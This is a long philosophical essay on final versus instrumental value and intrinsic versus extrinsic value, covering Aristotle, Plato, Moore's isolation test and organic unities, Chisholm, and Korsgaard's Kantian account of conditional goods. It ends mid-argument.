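# Final and instrumental value, intrinsic and extrinsic value

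## Valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means

People value some things as means and others as ends. Someone who wants money to buy food, and food to stop being hungry, values the money for what it leads to. Philosophers say that a thing has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and final value if it is good for its own sake. A closely related distinction is between the value a thing has in itself and the value it gets from its relations to other things. For most of the history of ethics, writers treated the two distinctions as one.

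Much in ethics depends on which things have final value. In the basic form of consequentialism, an act is right if and only if its consequences contain more final value than those of the alternatives. A consequentialist who added the value of a painkiller to the value of the relief it brings would count one good twice. The distinction also matters to researchers who collect people's values to guide AI systems, because some of their methods set aside aims that people hold only as means.

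### Where the questions stop

Suppose a woman takes groceries to a neighbour who has broken a leg, and someone asks her why that is a good thing to do. She may answer that he needs food and can't get to the shop. If asked why it is good that he gets what he needs, she may say that hunger is distressing and a meal ends the distress. If asked what is good about ending distress, most people can only say that it just is good.

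The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a similar chain of answers to the question of why something is good. Helping others is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases people. Such a chain must end even if nobody tires of asking, because each answer before the last explains one thing's goodness by another's, and the explanation is incomplete until it reaches something whose goodness does not come from anything else.

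People stop at different points when asked why something is good. Someone might say that it is good for needs to be met and give no further reason. Hedonists hold that every such chain of reasons ends in pleasure or the absence of pain. The American philosopher William Frankena listed many more stopping points, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People who disagree about where a chain stops disagree about what has final value, and they cannot settle this by asking "why?" again.

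A chain of reasons can also end with what is good for a particular person. Exercise is good because it promotes health, and someone may add that health just is good for whoever has it. If John is a villain, his health is still good for him, but one could deny that it makes the world better, or even hold that it makes the world worse. "It just is good" can therefore express either a judgement about a person's interests or a moral judgement.

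Philosophers have turned the thought behind the chain into a general argument, the regress argument:

1. Some things are good derivatively. Their goodness comes from the goodness of something else to which they stand in some relation, as the goodness of the groceries comes from that of the meal.
2. Whatever passes on goodness in this way is itself good, either derivatively or not.
3. A chain of derivative goods cannot go on for ever.
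4. Nor can it run in a circle.
5. So each such chain ends in something that is good non-derivatively, and that thing has final value.

Premises 3 and 4 carry the weight, and one thought supports both. If everyone in a line of people has borrowed the same ten pounds from the next person along, someone must have had ten pounds to begin with. An endless line, or a ring of borrowers, leaves the money unexplained. (John Dewey and Monroe Beardsley doubted that goodness works like this.)

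Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is fairly limited. *Jamieson on Intrinsic Value*, a set of lecture notes, presents the argument in much this form and adds that it supports only value as an end, not the other things that writers call intrinsic value. Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, concludes even more modestly that the argument shows the idea of final value to be a necessary part of our thinking about moral value, but does not prove that anything has such value. That seems about right, because Premise 1 assumes that some things are good, and a sceptic who thinks that nothing is good can reject it while accepting all the rest.

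Aristotle gave an early version of the numbered argument in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He begins by observing that some pursuits serve others. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding, like other military action, serves strategy, which aims at victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, "the process would go on to infinity" and our desire would be "empty and vain". Aristotle is writing here about what people desire and choose, whereas the numbered argument is about what is good.

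Aristotle also seeks a chief good, for the sake of which we desire everything else. The regress argument alone cannot establish that there is one, because one chain of desires might end at knowledge and another at friendship. Aristotle states his claim about the chief good as a conditional, and a few chapters later he allows that there may be several final ends, in which case the chief good will be the most final of them.

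### Goods that people want for both reasons

Plato, in *Republic*, has Glaucon, one of Socrates' companions, sort goods by why people want them:

- Some we welcome for their own sake and not for what comes after. Glaucon's examples are joy and the harmless pleasures that leave nothing behind except the enjoyment.
- Some we would accept only for their rewards. Exercise, medical treatment, the practice of medicine and money-making belong here, and Glaucon calls them laborious and painful, yet beneficial.
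- Some we love both for themselves and for their consequences, such as understanding, sight and health.

Socrates places justice among the goods that we love both for their own sake and for their results. Glaucon replies that most people see it as drudgery, worth doing only for its rewards, and he asks for a defence of justice that leaves the rewards out. He imagines a perfectly just man whom everybody takes for a criminal, and a perfectly unjust man with a spotless reputation. If the just man still has the better life, justice must be worth something apart from the honours and gifts it earns him. Aristotle uses a similar test in passing when he says that we would choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues even "if nothing resulted from them".

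Some goods, such as sight, can be valued both as a means and for their own sake, so "instrumental" and "merely instrumental" mean different things. Something with instrumental value is a means to something else. The word "merely" adds that it has no value for its own sake, and that claim needs separate evidence. If a woman says that she values her eyesight because it lets her drive, it doesn't follow that she would give it up if someone else drove her. Aristotle makes the same distinction. He calls wealth "merely useful" but counts intelligence and sight among the things good in themselves, even though we also pursue them for the sake of other things. In his view, happiness is the only thing we always choose for itself and never for the sake of anything else.

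Readers usually take Glaucon to be drawing the modern line between final and instrumental value, so that what a thing is worth "because of itself" leaves out all its effects. Some scholars think he draws a different line. *What are the Wages of Justice?*, an article on the passage, points out that Socrates defends justice for itself partly on the grounds that it puts the soul in order and brings it the greatest pleasures, which look like effects. When Socrates later turns to the things that arise from justice, he lists only rewards from gods and people who have recognised the just person as just. On this reading, Glaucon separates effects that need no audience from effects that do. Medical treatment seems to be an awkward case, since a patient can get well without anyone noticing. But the thought experiment fits the reading, because Glaucon strips the just man of his reputation and leaves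 the condition of his soul unchanged. The *Republic* is useful for showing that people can want one thing for both reasons, but it is a less reliable source for a definition of final value.

### Valuing and being valuable

Valuing is an attitude a person has, while being valuable is a feature of a thing, and either can exist without the other. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives several examples. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years, though nobody valued it as a means until people discovered what it could do. A miser values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it buys. A child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although the bear, according to Langton, has no value at all.

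When applied to goodness, the regress argument concerns what could explain the value of the groceries, but it cannot show that everyone who values means also values some end. As Tenen (2022) allows in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, a person might value one thing for the sake of another without valuing anything for itself. That might be irrational, but people can have irrational attitudes.

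The philosopher David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. T. M. Scanlon held that it is to see oneself as having reasons for certain positive attitudes and actions towards the thing. Tenen builds on such accounts to distinguish valuing a thing for its own sake from valuing it for the sake of something else. People protect, acquire and share things they value in either way, but they do so for different reasons. Someone who values a thing for the sake of something else tends to want it to contribute to that other thing, and to treat this want as a reason for responses such as protecting or acquiring it. Someone who values it for its own sake responds in such ways without that further purpose.

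For Tenen, valuing something as a means requires both wanting to use it and seeing a reason to. A window shopper who longs to use an expensive coat but sees no reason to buy it does not value the coat as a means. A student who judges that it would be best to spend the evening in the library but has no desire to go does not value the library for the sake of studying, though he may wish he did.

The fitting-attitude analysis holds that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude, that is, to merit one. As Rabinowicz (2013) states it in *Value*, a thing has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for the sake of its effects. On this analysis, the miser is mistaken because money does not merit the attitude he takes to it. Versions of the idea go back to Henry Sidgwick and Franz Brentano in the 1880s,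 and Scanlon revived it in 1998 in terms of reasons rather than fittingness. A common worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* discusses, is that the analysis has the explanation backwards, and that it is fitting to value a thing because the thing is valuable. A. C. Ewing, who defended the analysis in the 1940s, answered that the thing's ordinary, factual characteristics make the attitude fitting, so its goodness need not be a separate ground. A harder case is a demon who will make people suffer severely unless they value him for his own sake. The threat gives them an excellent reason to value him, but it does not make him any better. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, and it has proved difficult to say which reasons are of the wrong kind without relying on the notion of value.

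### What value rests on

Ewing's answer draws on the widely accepted thesis that anything that has value has it because of features that are not themselves evaluative. Philosophers say that value "supervenes on" these features, or that they "ground" it. The thesis can seem to threaten the idea of final value. If even the last thing in the chain is good because of something, its goodness may seem derivative too.

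The value of something can have an explanation without being derivative. Suppose a neighbour with a broken leg feels content after a meal, and that this experience is good for its own sake. It may be good because it is pleasant, but pleasantness is a feature of the experience, not a further good thing from which the experience gets its value. The groceries for the meal, by contrast, are good because what they lead to is good. Value is derivative only when it is explained by the value of something else.

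A thing's value may rest on features that belong to it alone or on features that involve the world around it. An intrinsic property, such as mass, is one that a thing has regardless of how it is related to anything else. Weight is extrinsic because it depends on the surrounding gravity, and being an uncle and being six metres from a rhododendron are also extrinsic. David Lewis's test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), is that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in their extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ. A perfect forgery of a banknote has the same shape, paper and ink as the real note, but it did not come from the central bank.

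Writers on value often use "relational" to mean "extrinsic", which is mostly harmless, but the words are not equivalent. Having longer legs than arms is a relational property, but it is intrinsic, because the relation holds between parts of one body and a duplicate of that body would have the property too. Even the standard examples of intrinsic properties are open to some doubt. An object's shape may depend on the curvature of the space it occupies, although most discussions set this aside and treat being round as intrinsic.

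With these pieces in place the four terms have exact senses:

- Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, as an end.
- Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else.
- Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in virtue of its intrinsic properties alone.
- Extrinsic value is the value a thing has at least partly in virtue of its relations to other things.

The banknote has instrumental value because people can buy things with it. This value is extrinsic because it depends on what other people will accept. Langton classes instrumental value as a kind of extrinsic value, which makes sense, since a thing is a means only in relation to what it helps bring about. The neighbour's contentment has final value, and it also has intrinsic value if pleasantness is an intrinsic property of an experience.

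In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen explain that, on the traditional view, final and intrinsic value coincide because to value a thing for its own sake just is to value it for the properties it has in itself. Korsgaard (1996) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, that the two are separate.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ends and means from intrinsic and extrinsic goods, but many authors do not keep the two pairs of terms separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value follows tradition in using "intrinsic" for what is here called final value, and notes that this choice is not meant to endorse or reject the view that such value rests on intrinsic properties alone. Langton likewise writes of valuing a thing "intrinsically" to mean valuing it "for its own sake". When an author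 contrasts "intrinsic" with "instrumental", "intrinsic" usually means "final", and only the author's argument will show whether they are also making a claim about intrinsic properties.

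## Moore's intrinsic value and the isolation test

The English philosopher G. E. Moore used "intrinsic value" in two senses. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he used it for what is good as an end, and he proposed to identify such things by imagining each existing alone. In a 1922 paper, which Korsgaard later discussed, he defined it as value that depends only on what a thing is like in itself.

### The test and the definition

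In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore gives a test for which things have intrinsic value. We imagine that a thing exists "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the world, and ask whether its existence would still be good. If so, it has intrinsic value, and we can judge how much by comparing its isolated existence with that of other things. Moore offered this as a method, not a definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought the concept of goodness was too simple to break down into other concepts, whereas "vixen" can be broken down into "female" and "fox".

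Moore eventually defined intrinsic value, though without analysing goodness itself. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) calls a kind of value intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and in what degree, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". Westacott (1994), in *Some objections to an objectivist conception of intrinsic value*, notes that Moore tried several definitions and seems to have been least dissatisfied with this one. It fits his earlier isolation test well, since something whose value depends on nothing outside it should keep that value when everything else is gone.

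Moore wanted his definition of intrinsic value to capture what people mean to defend when they call goodness "objective". Suppose that "better" just meant "better fitted to survive". It would then be an objective fact which of two types of human being is better, but that fact would depend on their circumstances and on the laws of nature, so the better type here might be the worse type elsewhere. People who call goodness objective would reject this theory as firmly as they reject the theory that goodness is a matter of someone's feelings. Moore concludes that what they really care about is whether goodness is intrinsic.

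### Why exact duplicates must be equal in value

The 1922 definition has a consequence that is easy to derive:

1. Whether a thing has intrinsic value, and how much, depends solely on its intrinsic nature.
2. Exact duplicates have the same intrinsic nature.
3. So exact duplicates have the same intrinsic value, in the same degree.

If N(x) is the intrinsic nature of x and V(x) is its intrinsic value, then by Moore's definition V(x) = f(N(x)) for some function f. So if N(x) = N(y), then V(x) = V(y). Likewise, if a thing has the same intrinsic nature at two times, it has the same intrinsic value at both, whatever has changed around it.

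Premise 2 depends on what counts as a thing's nature. Each of two matching yellow patches has a property the other lacks, that of being that particular patch. Moore counts only differences that make things "not exactly alike" as differences in intrinsic nature, so he excludes this one. Differences of degree count, such as that between a loud sound and a soft one. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, agree that intrinsic value depends only on qualitative properties. They think this follows from universalizability, the principle that like cases call for like judgements, and would rather not make it true by definition.

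When Moore says that exact duplicates must have the same intrinsic value, he means that they would have it even in universes with quite different causal laws, just as an exact copy of a yellow patch would be yellow in any universe. This is stronger than saying that no two actual duplicates differ in value, which would be trivially true if nothing had a duplicate. It is also stronger than saying that causal laws keep the values of duplicates equal. Suppose the laws of psychology guaranteed that any exact copy of a certain vase would please everyone who saw it. Every copy would share the vase's power to please, but only while those laws held. Moore's requirement rules out every account on which a thing's value consists in someone's feelings about it, because a copy of the vase could exist where there was nobody to have those feelings. Moore admitted that he did not know what kind of necessity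 this "must" expressed, and he could not see how to derive it from any law of logic.

Moore also denied that goodness is an intrinsic property. A complete description of a thing would have to mention its colour and size, but it could leave out how good the thing is.

### Four things in isolation

The isolation test is easiest to apply to a banknote. In a world that contained only a banknote, there would be no shops, buyers or central bank, and the note would be a printed piece of paper. Moore writes in *The Ideal* that when we isolate a mere means in this way, its "intrinsic worthlessness becomes apparent". The duplicates principle leads to the same conclusion, since a perfect forgery must have as much intrinsic value as the real note.

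Moore designed the isolation test partly to catch less obvious cases in which people suppose that whatever they cannot do without must be good in itself. His example is freedom. He says that possibly nothing very good could exist in this world without it, but that it has no value in itself. Frankena put freedom on his list of final goods, so understanding the test does not guarantee agreement about its results.

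Moore used the test mainly to make a comparison. The hedonists he opposed held that one whole is better than another if and only if it contains more pleasure. In *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he imagines a world that contains nothing except pleasure. If it contains 101 units of pleasure, and a second world contains 100 units together with knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities, these hedonists have to say that the first world is better. Moore concluded that it is worse, and he thought it almost impossible for anyone who fully understood the hedonists' answer to accept it. He added that, on their view, a drunkard who is delighted to be breaking crockery is in a state as valuable as that of someone who fully appreciates *King Lear*, provided the quantity of pleasure is the same.

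Moore admitted that he could not prove any of this to someone who considered the case clearly and disagreed. A hedonist might add that love and knowledge usually bring pleasure, and that it is hard to keep the totals fixed while imagining the two worlds. The comparison also shows little about pleasure by itself, which could pass the isolation test, and be good when nothing else exists, even if other things also add to the value of a world. By 1912 Moore suspected that pleasure fails the test. It seemed to him that every intrinsic good must be a complex whole, and that nothing as simple as pleasure, however intense, could be any good alone.

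Moore's view of beauty changed more sharply. In *Principia Ethica* he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see, one with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, though in *The Ideal* he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of being conscious of it. Nine years later, in *Intrinsic Value*, he wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness, which leaves the beautiful world with no intrinsic value. The isolation test still posed the same question, and Moore acknowledged that only reflective judgement can answer it.

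Knowledge is harder to isolate because most of it, Moore thinks, is important chiefly for what it leads to. To set these effects aside, he imagines in *The Ideal* a single person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of it unreal, under an illusion so complete that it never disappoints him. Moore judges that this universe would be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company existed. He thinks it would be worse partly because those good things are missing, but also merely because the man's beliefs are false. Yet a true belief by itself seems to him to have little or no value.

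(Strictly speaking, nobody can isolate such knowledge at all. To know that a mountain exists, someone must be right about the mountain, so no world could contain the knowledge and nothing else.)

### Wholes that are worth more than their parts

Moore uses the principle of organic unities to explain how knowledge can add so much value to a state when it is worth almost nothing alone. The principle is that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. *Moore in the Middle* (2003) quotes the philosopher Thomas Baldwin's remark that Bradley had already stated the principle expressly.

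Moore's main example, from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, is consciousness of a beautiful object. It has two parts, the object and the consciousness. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it. Consciousness is present whenever anyone is aware of anything, and many such states have very little value, even when there is nothing wrong with their objects. But consciousness of a beautiful object is very good.

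Suppose an unseen painting has a value of 1. Someone staring at a blank wall is in a state worth 1, and since the wall is worth 0, consciousness seems to contribute 1. If the value of a whole were the sum of the values of its parts, seeing the painting would be worth 2. If we judge that it is worth 10, the other 8 belongs to the whole rather than to either part.

This is consistent with arithmetic because each 1 is the value that a part would have if it existed alone. When the parts exist together they are also related, since the consciousness is consciousness *of* the painting, and adding up their separate values leaves that relation out. A whole can also be worse than the sum of its parts. Moore thought that the emotion appropriate to beauty has little or no value by itself, but that a person who feels it towards something ugly is often in a positively bad state.

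The principle blocks an argument for hedonism that Moore took seriously. The argument assumes that nothing is good unless it contains some pleasure. If A is the pleasure in any good whole and B is everything else in it, then B alone is worth nothing or less, because the whole would not be good without A. It seems to follow that A and B together cannot be worth more than A, and therefore that only more pleasure can make anything better. In *Intrinsic Value*, Moore rejects the last step because the whole may be worth 10 even if A is worth 2 and B is worth 0.

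Moore held that a part has the same intrinsic value within a whole as it has alone. The painting is still worth 1 when someone looks at it, and a part that has no value alone has none in the whole either. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he compares inferring that a part gains value by belonging to a valuable whole to arguing that, because the number of two stones is two, each stone is also two. The duplicates principle requires Moore's view, because the painting has the same intrinsic nature whether or not anyone is looking.

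A part of a good whole resembles a means in that the good would not exist without it. But a means is necessary only because of the laws of nature, while a part is necessary under any laws. Under other laws, the contentment that follows a meal might exist without the meal and be just as good. When the whole is a person's seeing a painting, it could not exist without the seeing under any laws, because the seeing is part of it.

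### Chisholm's two versions

Pleasure is hard to imagine in a world with nothing else in it, not even someone to feel it. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm kept Moore's idea but changed what has to be absent. He took the bearers of intrinsic value to be states of affairs, such as Ann's being pleased. On his first version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly puts it, such a state is intrinsically good if its goodness could be all the goodness there is in the world. Ann, her chair and the room she sits in can all exist in that world, as long as her being pleased is the only good thing in it.

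Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee objected that Chisholm's proposal fails in its details, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees but still finds the general idea promising. A case of prevention shows how a proposal of this kind might go wrong. In a world where a painkiller saves someone from agony and nothing pleasant ever happens, the presence of the painkiller may be the only good thing, if being free of pain is merely neutral. Yet it is good only as a means. Chisholm could reply that he meant to count only non-derivative goodness, but that is the notion he was trying to define.

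Chisholm's *Defining Intrinsic Value* (1980) replies to Bodanszky and Conee with a different version of the test, in which we isolate the state in thought rather than in the world. We contemplate Ann's being pleased as such, without reference to its circumstances or consequences, and ask whether a favourable attitude towards it would be fitting. If so, the state is intrinsically good. This version doesn't require a world with only one good thing in it, so the painkiller example is no longer a problem. But the test now relies on the idea of a fitting attitude, so it needs some way to exclude the case of the demon who threatens people into valuing him.

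### What isolation removes

Isolation removes all of a thing's relations to other things, and being a means to something is only one of those relations. If a thing would still be good alone, that is strong evidence that it is not good merely as a means. If it would not, we learn only that its value depends somehow on the rest of the world. The banknote fails the test because it is a means. A wedding ring might also fail, since a world containing only the ring would contain no marriage, but its owner may value it for its history rather than for anything it brings about.

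*Value Theory* (2014) discusses the claim that pleasure is good only when the person who feels it is morally virtuous. This goodness depends on a relation between the pleasure and the virtue, so it is not intrinsic on a strict definition like Moore's, though it is on a looser one. *Value Theory* adopts the looser definition and argues that the choice makes no substantive difference, because any claim made with one definition can also be made with the other. A follower of Moore could say that the good thing is the whole state of a virtuous person's being pleased, which keeps its value in isolation. This argument seems right for adding up how much good there is, but it is less reassuring for telling ends from means, because the pleasure by itself fails the isolation test without being a means to anything.

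A value can also pass the isolation test without being intrinsic under the 1922 definition. Suppose someone holds that a manuscript is good for its own sake because it is the only copy. In a world with nothing else in it, the manuscript would still be the only copy, so it would keep this value. But an exact duplicate on a shelf of identical copies would have the same intrinsic nature without being unique, so by the stricter duplicates principle the value cannot be intrinsic.

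A test for final value alone would have to remove less than Moore's did. Glaucon took away the just man's reputation and rewards and left the rest of the world in place. Chisholm's second version sets aside circumstances as well as consequences, so it still removes too much for this purpose. If we set aside only the consequences, we still consider the ring's connection to a marriage but disregard what the banknote could buy.

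## Korsgaard's argument for two distinctions

In "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that whether a thing is an end or a means is a separate question from where its goodness comes from. A wedding ring, for example, can fail Moore's isolation test even if its owner does not value it as a means.

Korsgaard discusses the goodness that makes something "worthy of choice", not the rightness of actions and institutions or the moral worth of people's characters. She also distinguishes judging that something is good of its kind from judging that it is a good kind of thing, as when we say that books or health are good. An excellent thumbscrew is good of its kind, but few people would say that thumbscrews are good.

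### Two questions about a good thing

A blog discussion, *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), reproduces the central passage of the 1983 paper. Korsgaard begins with the standard practice of contrasting "intrinsic" goods with "instrumental" ones, such as tools, money and chores. She calls this "a false contrast", and her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To call a thing instrumentally good is to say that people value it for the sake of something else.
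2. The opposite of this is valuing a thing for its own sake, as an end.
3. To call a thing intrinsically good is to say that it has its goodness in itself, which concerns the source of the goodness and not the way anyone values the thing.
4. The opposite of this is getting goodness from some other source, which makes a thing extrinsically good.
5. How people value a thing and where its goodness comes from are different questions.
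6. So there are two distinctions, and "intrinsic" and "instrumental" are not opposites, because they belong to different ones.

Premise 3 is partly a claim about words. Someone who uses "intrinsic" to mean "for its own sake", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, can reject it. But they still need some way to ask whether something good for its own sake gets its goodness from anything outside it.

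The argument does not yet show that anything good as an end gets its goodness from an outside source. "Triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" have different meanings but apply to the same triangles. Likewise, the things that are good as ends might be exactly the things that are intrinsically good. Korsgaard needs a further claim, which *A Distinction in Value* states as "There are final values that are not intrinsic." She supports it with examples and an interpretation of Kant.

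How Korsgaard draws the two distinctions is also a problem. Michael Pakaluk, who started the discussion in *Distinguished Distinctions*, pointed out that one concerns how we value things while the other concerns what has value. This matters because people can value things mistakenly. A miser values money as an end, and money's value comes from elsewhere, but that does not make money an extrinsically good end.

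Pakaluk suggested stating both distinctions in terms of goodness. A thing is then instrumentally good if it is good because it produces something good, and finally good if it is good in some other way. Korsgaard's main point still holds, since we can still ask where a final good gets its goodness. But her examples must now show that some things with an outside source of goodness are good as ends, not merely that people treat them as ends.

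### What goes wrong when the two are merged

Langton explains why Korsgaard objects to both ways of merging the distinctions. One is to say that to be intrinsically good is just to be valued by someone as an end. A child's teddy bear would then become intrinsically good as soon as the child loved it for its own sake. We could no longer ask where the bear's goodness came from, or whether it had any, because the child's attitude would already have settled both questions. Korsgaard thinks this makes goodness too subjective.

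The other way is to say that only what is good in itself can be good as an end. This has an odd effect on everything that is good because people enjoy it. Consider a detective story:

1. Whatever is good is either good in itself or good merely as a means.
2. The story is good because people enjoy reading it.
3. So its goodness depends on something outside it, and it is not good in itself.
4. So it is good merely as a means to pleasure.

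The same reasoning would make pleasure the end and music, chess and country walks only means to it. Korsgaard treats this as one of the serious consequences of confusing the two distinctions. If we keep them apart, premise 1 is false, because it leaves out things that are good as ends but get their goodness from something else. The story's goodness can depend on its readers without the story being merely a means of pleasing them.

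The detective story example comes from *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (Korsgaard 1986), a companion to the earlier paper. Korsgaard says it is absurd to think that someone who reads detective stories in the evening to relax does so in the same spirit as she goes to the dentist. She goes to the dentist to have her teeth repaired and would skip the drilling if she could. Although she wants to relax when she reads, she reads for the pleasure of it, which Korsgaard counts as reading for its own sake.

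Korsgaard makes a similar point about walking. Someone who walks to the bank wants to be at the bank, and the walk is over when he arrives. If he goes further, he is no longer walking to the bank, whereas someone taking a walk can continue past the bank and still be doing the same thing. Taking a walk is also useful because people need exercise, and Korsgaard thinks this need is part of what makes walking pleasant. She calls the walk a "conditional end". People take it for its own sake, but it would not be worth taking if human bodies were very different.

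A hedonist could accept all this about how reading and walking feel and still say that only pleasure makes them worthwhile. Korsgaard's distinction removes one argument for that view without refuting it. We can no longer infer that a thing is merely a means to pleasure just because it would not be good if nobody enjoyed it.

### The mink coat and the frying pan

Korsgaard's best-known examples are things that people make to be used. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker quotes her on whether a mink coat is valuable as a means or as an end. She answers that it can hardly be valuable only as a means of keeping warm, since people who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas gave better protection. Someone might list a mink coat among the things he has always wanted, next to adventure, travel or peace of mind.

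Yet she thinks it would be absurd to call the coat intrinsically valuable. "A coat is essentially instrumental", she writes, because we would never think about coats if human beings did not respond to cold as they do. The coat's value depends on conditions that are "physiological, economic, and symbolic". The duplicates principle gives the same result. An exact copy of the coat would have the same intrinsic nature on a planet whose inhabitants have thick fur and never feel cold, but nobody there would have much reason to want it.

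Her other examples include handsome china and gorgeously enamelled frying pans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggests that such pans are good for their own sakes because of the role they play in our lives. The encyclopedia also quotes her as saying that luxurious instruments "are valued for their own sakes under the condition of their usefulness".

Suppose a cook owns an enamelled pan and a plain steel one that fries just as well. If she valued them only for frying, she would not care which she kept. But she would be sorry to lose the enamelled pan, which she hangs where she can see it. She still cares about it as a pan. If it cracked whenever it was heated, she might keep it as an ornament, but it would no longer be the splendid piece of kitchen equipment she prized.

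In the 1986 paper Korsgaard says that people can choose some instrumental things as ends, on condition that they are useful. These things are instrumental by their nature, because people make them for a purpose or understand them as serving one, but they are also beautiful, interesting or pleasant. People would not value the pan in this way if it were useless, but they don't have it only for frying.

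The buyer's refusal to accept a parka shows that warmth isn't all he wants, but he may still want the coat for some other purpose, such as impressing the neighbours, which a parka would not do. To rule this out, we would have to offer him something that kept him warm and impressed the neighbours just as much, and then repeat the offer for any further purpose he might have. Even if he refused every exchange, we would have learned only that he values the coat as an end, and he might be as mistaken in this as the miser.

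Tucker thinks that the coat cannot have final value. He holds that a thing has final value only if its value does not derive from the value of something else, and the coat's value derives partly from the value of keeping out the cold. He suggests that the coat instead has sentimental value, because of its place in someone's hopes and plans, and he counts this as neither instrumental nor final. His objection assumes that the coat is valuable *because* it is useful. A defender of Korsgaard could reply that usefulness is only a condition of the coat's value, although her phrase "essentially instrumental" makes this reply harder to give. A later example of the same type, the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, avoids part of the problem because nobody needs to write with it any more.

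### Moore and Kant on good ends

Korsgaard compares Moore and Kant, who on her reading both kept the two distinctions separate. They disagreed about whether something can be good as an end while getting its goodness from something else. Moore thought it could not. He held that a good end is good whether or not anyone cares about it, and that people ought to value it because it is already good. Kant thought that many ends get their goodness from the interest people take in them.

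It is debatable whether Moore distinguished a thing's intrinsic value from its value as an end, since he used "intrinsic value" for both, and Tucker describes him as identifying the two. On either reading, Moore's view rules out good ends whose goodness is extrinsic.

Kant's view starts with the good will, which Korsgaard takes to be a perfectly rational will. In the first section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that nothing could be considered good "without limitation except a good will". Courage and perseverance are good for many purposes, but they can do great harm in someone whose will is bad, as when a burglar is brave and persistent. Kant says the same of power, riches, health and happiness.

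Happiness is the important case because people seek it for its own sake, yet Kant denies that it is good wherever it occurs. As Langton quotes him, an impartial spectator could take no delight in the uninterrupted prosperity of someone without a trace of a good will. So a cruel man's happiness is his end, but it isn't good. A decent person's happiness is good, but it would not be good without her good will. Being an end therefore differs from being intrinsically good, since something intrinsically good is good wherever it occurs.

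Korsgaard sets out a series of such conditions. Means are good if the ends they serve are good. Ends that morality does not require are good if they contribute to a person's happiness, and happiness is good if the person has a good will. For example, a train ticket is worth buying if the trip to the seaside is worth making. The trip is worth making if it adds to the traveller's happiness, and her happiness is good if her will is good. The ticket is a means to the trip, but her happiness is not a means to having a good will. The series therefore differs from the chain of reasons from groceries to the end of hunger, in which each thing was good for what it led to.

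A conditional good is not a second-rate good on this account. Korsgaard calls a thing objectively good if it is good unconditionally, or if it is good on some condition and that condition is met. The decent traveller's happiness passes this test, so nothing is missing from its goodness. (The idea may be much older than Kant. In *Distinguished Distinctions*, Eric Brown says that the Stoics regarded health as valuable as an end, though its value was conditional.)

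The disagreement between Moore and Kant also applies to the value of paintings. Moore attributes most of the goodness of seeing a painting to the whole formed by the painting and the experience of it, rather than to the painting alone. On Korsgaard's Kantian view, the painting itself can be good as an end when people are there to enjoy it. Both accounts can recognise the same amount of goodness, but they locate it differently. Korsgaard's seems closer to how people value paintings, since a gallery visitor usually cares about the picture rather than the fact that she is seeing it.

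Korsgaard also objects that theories like Moore's separate goodness from human needs and desires, which makes it look like an accident that we can care about good things. But she admits that these theories easily explain how someone can fail to want what is good, or can want what is bad. Theories that identify the good with whatever people desire or enjoy have trouble explaining either. She wants an account that connects goodness to human interests without making every interest good.

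### How choice confers value

Korsgaard draws from Kant the view that something is good if there is a sufficient reason to bring it about. The reason usually begins with a need or desire. It is sufficient only if it is universalizable, meaning that every rational being could accept it as a reason.

Suppose a man enjoys seeing a colleague humiliated. Someone who thinks all pleasure is good can say that his pleasure is good but her suffering outweighs it. On Moore's kind of theory, the malicious pleasure may be bad in itself. On the Kantian account, his wish to see her humiliated gives him a reason of sorts, but not a sufficient one, so his end isn't good and her suffering has nothing to outweigh. Korsgaard calls the requirement of sufficient reason a "positive test", because an end has to pass it to be good at all, and not just avoid getting in the way of other goods.

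She thinks that Kant must also explain where the goodness of these ends comes from. She sees an argument for this in his *Groundwork*, which can be put in steps:

1. We regard some of our ends as good, although their goodness is conditional.
2. If a conditional good is to be fully justified, the justification must eventually reach something unconditionally good, which is the source of its value.
3. Our desires cannot be that source, because a desire may itself be bad.
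4. We regard our ends as good when we have chosen them freely and rationally.
5. So our capacity for rational choice is the source of their goodness.
6. Every other rational being can reason in the same way, so I must treat their capacity for choice as having the same worth as mine.

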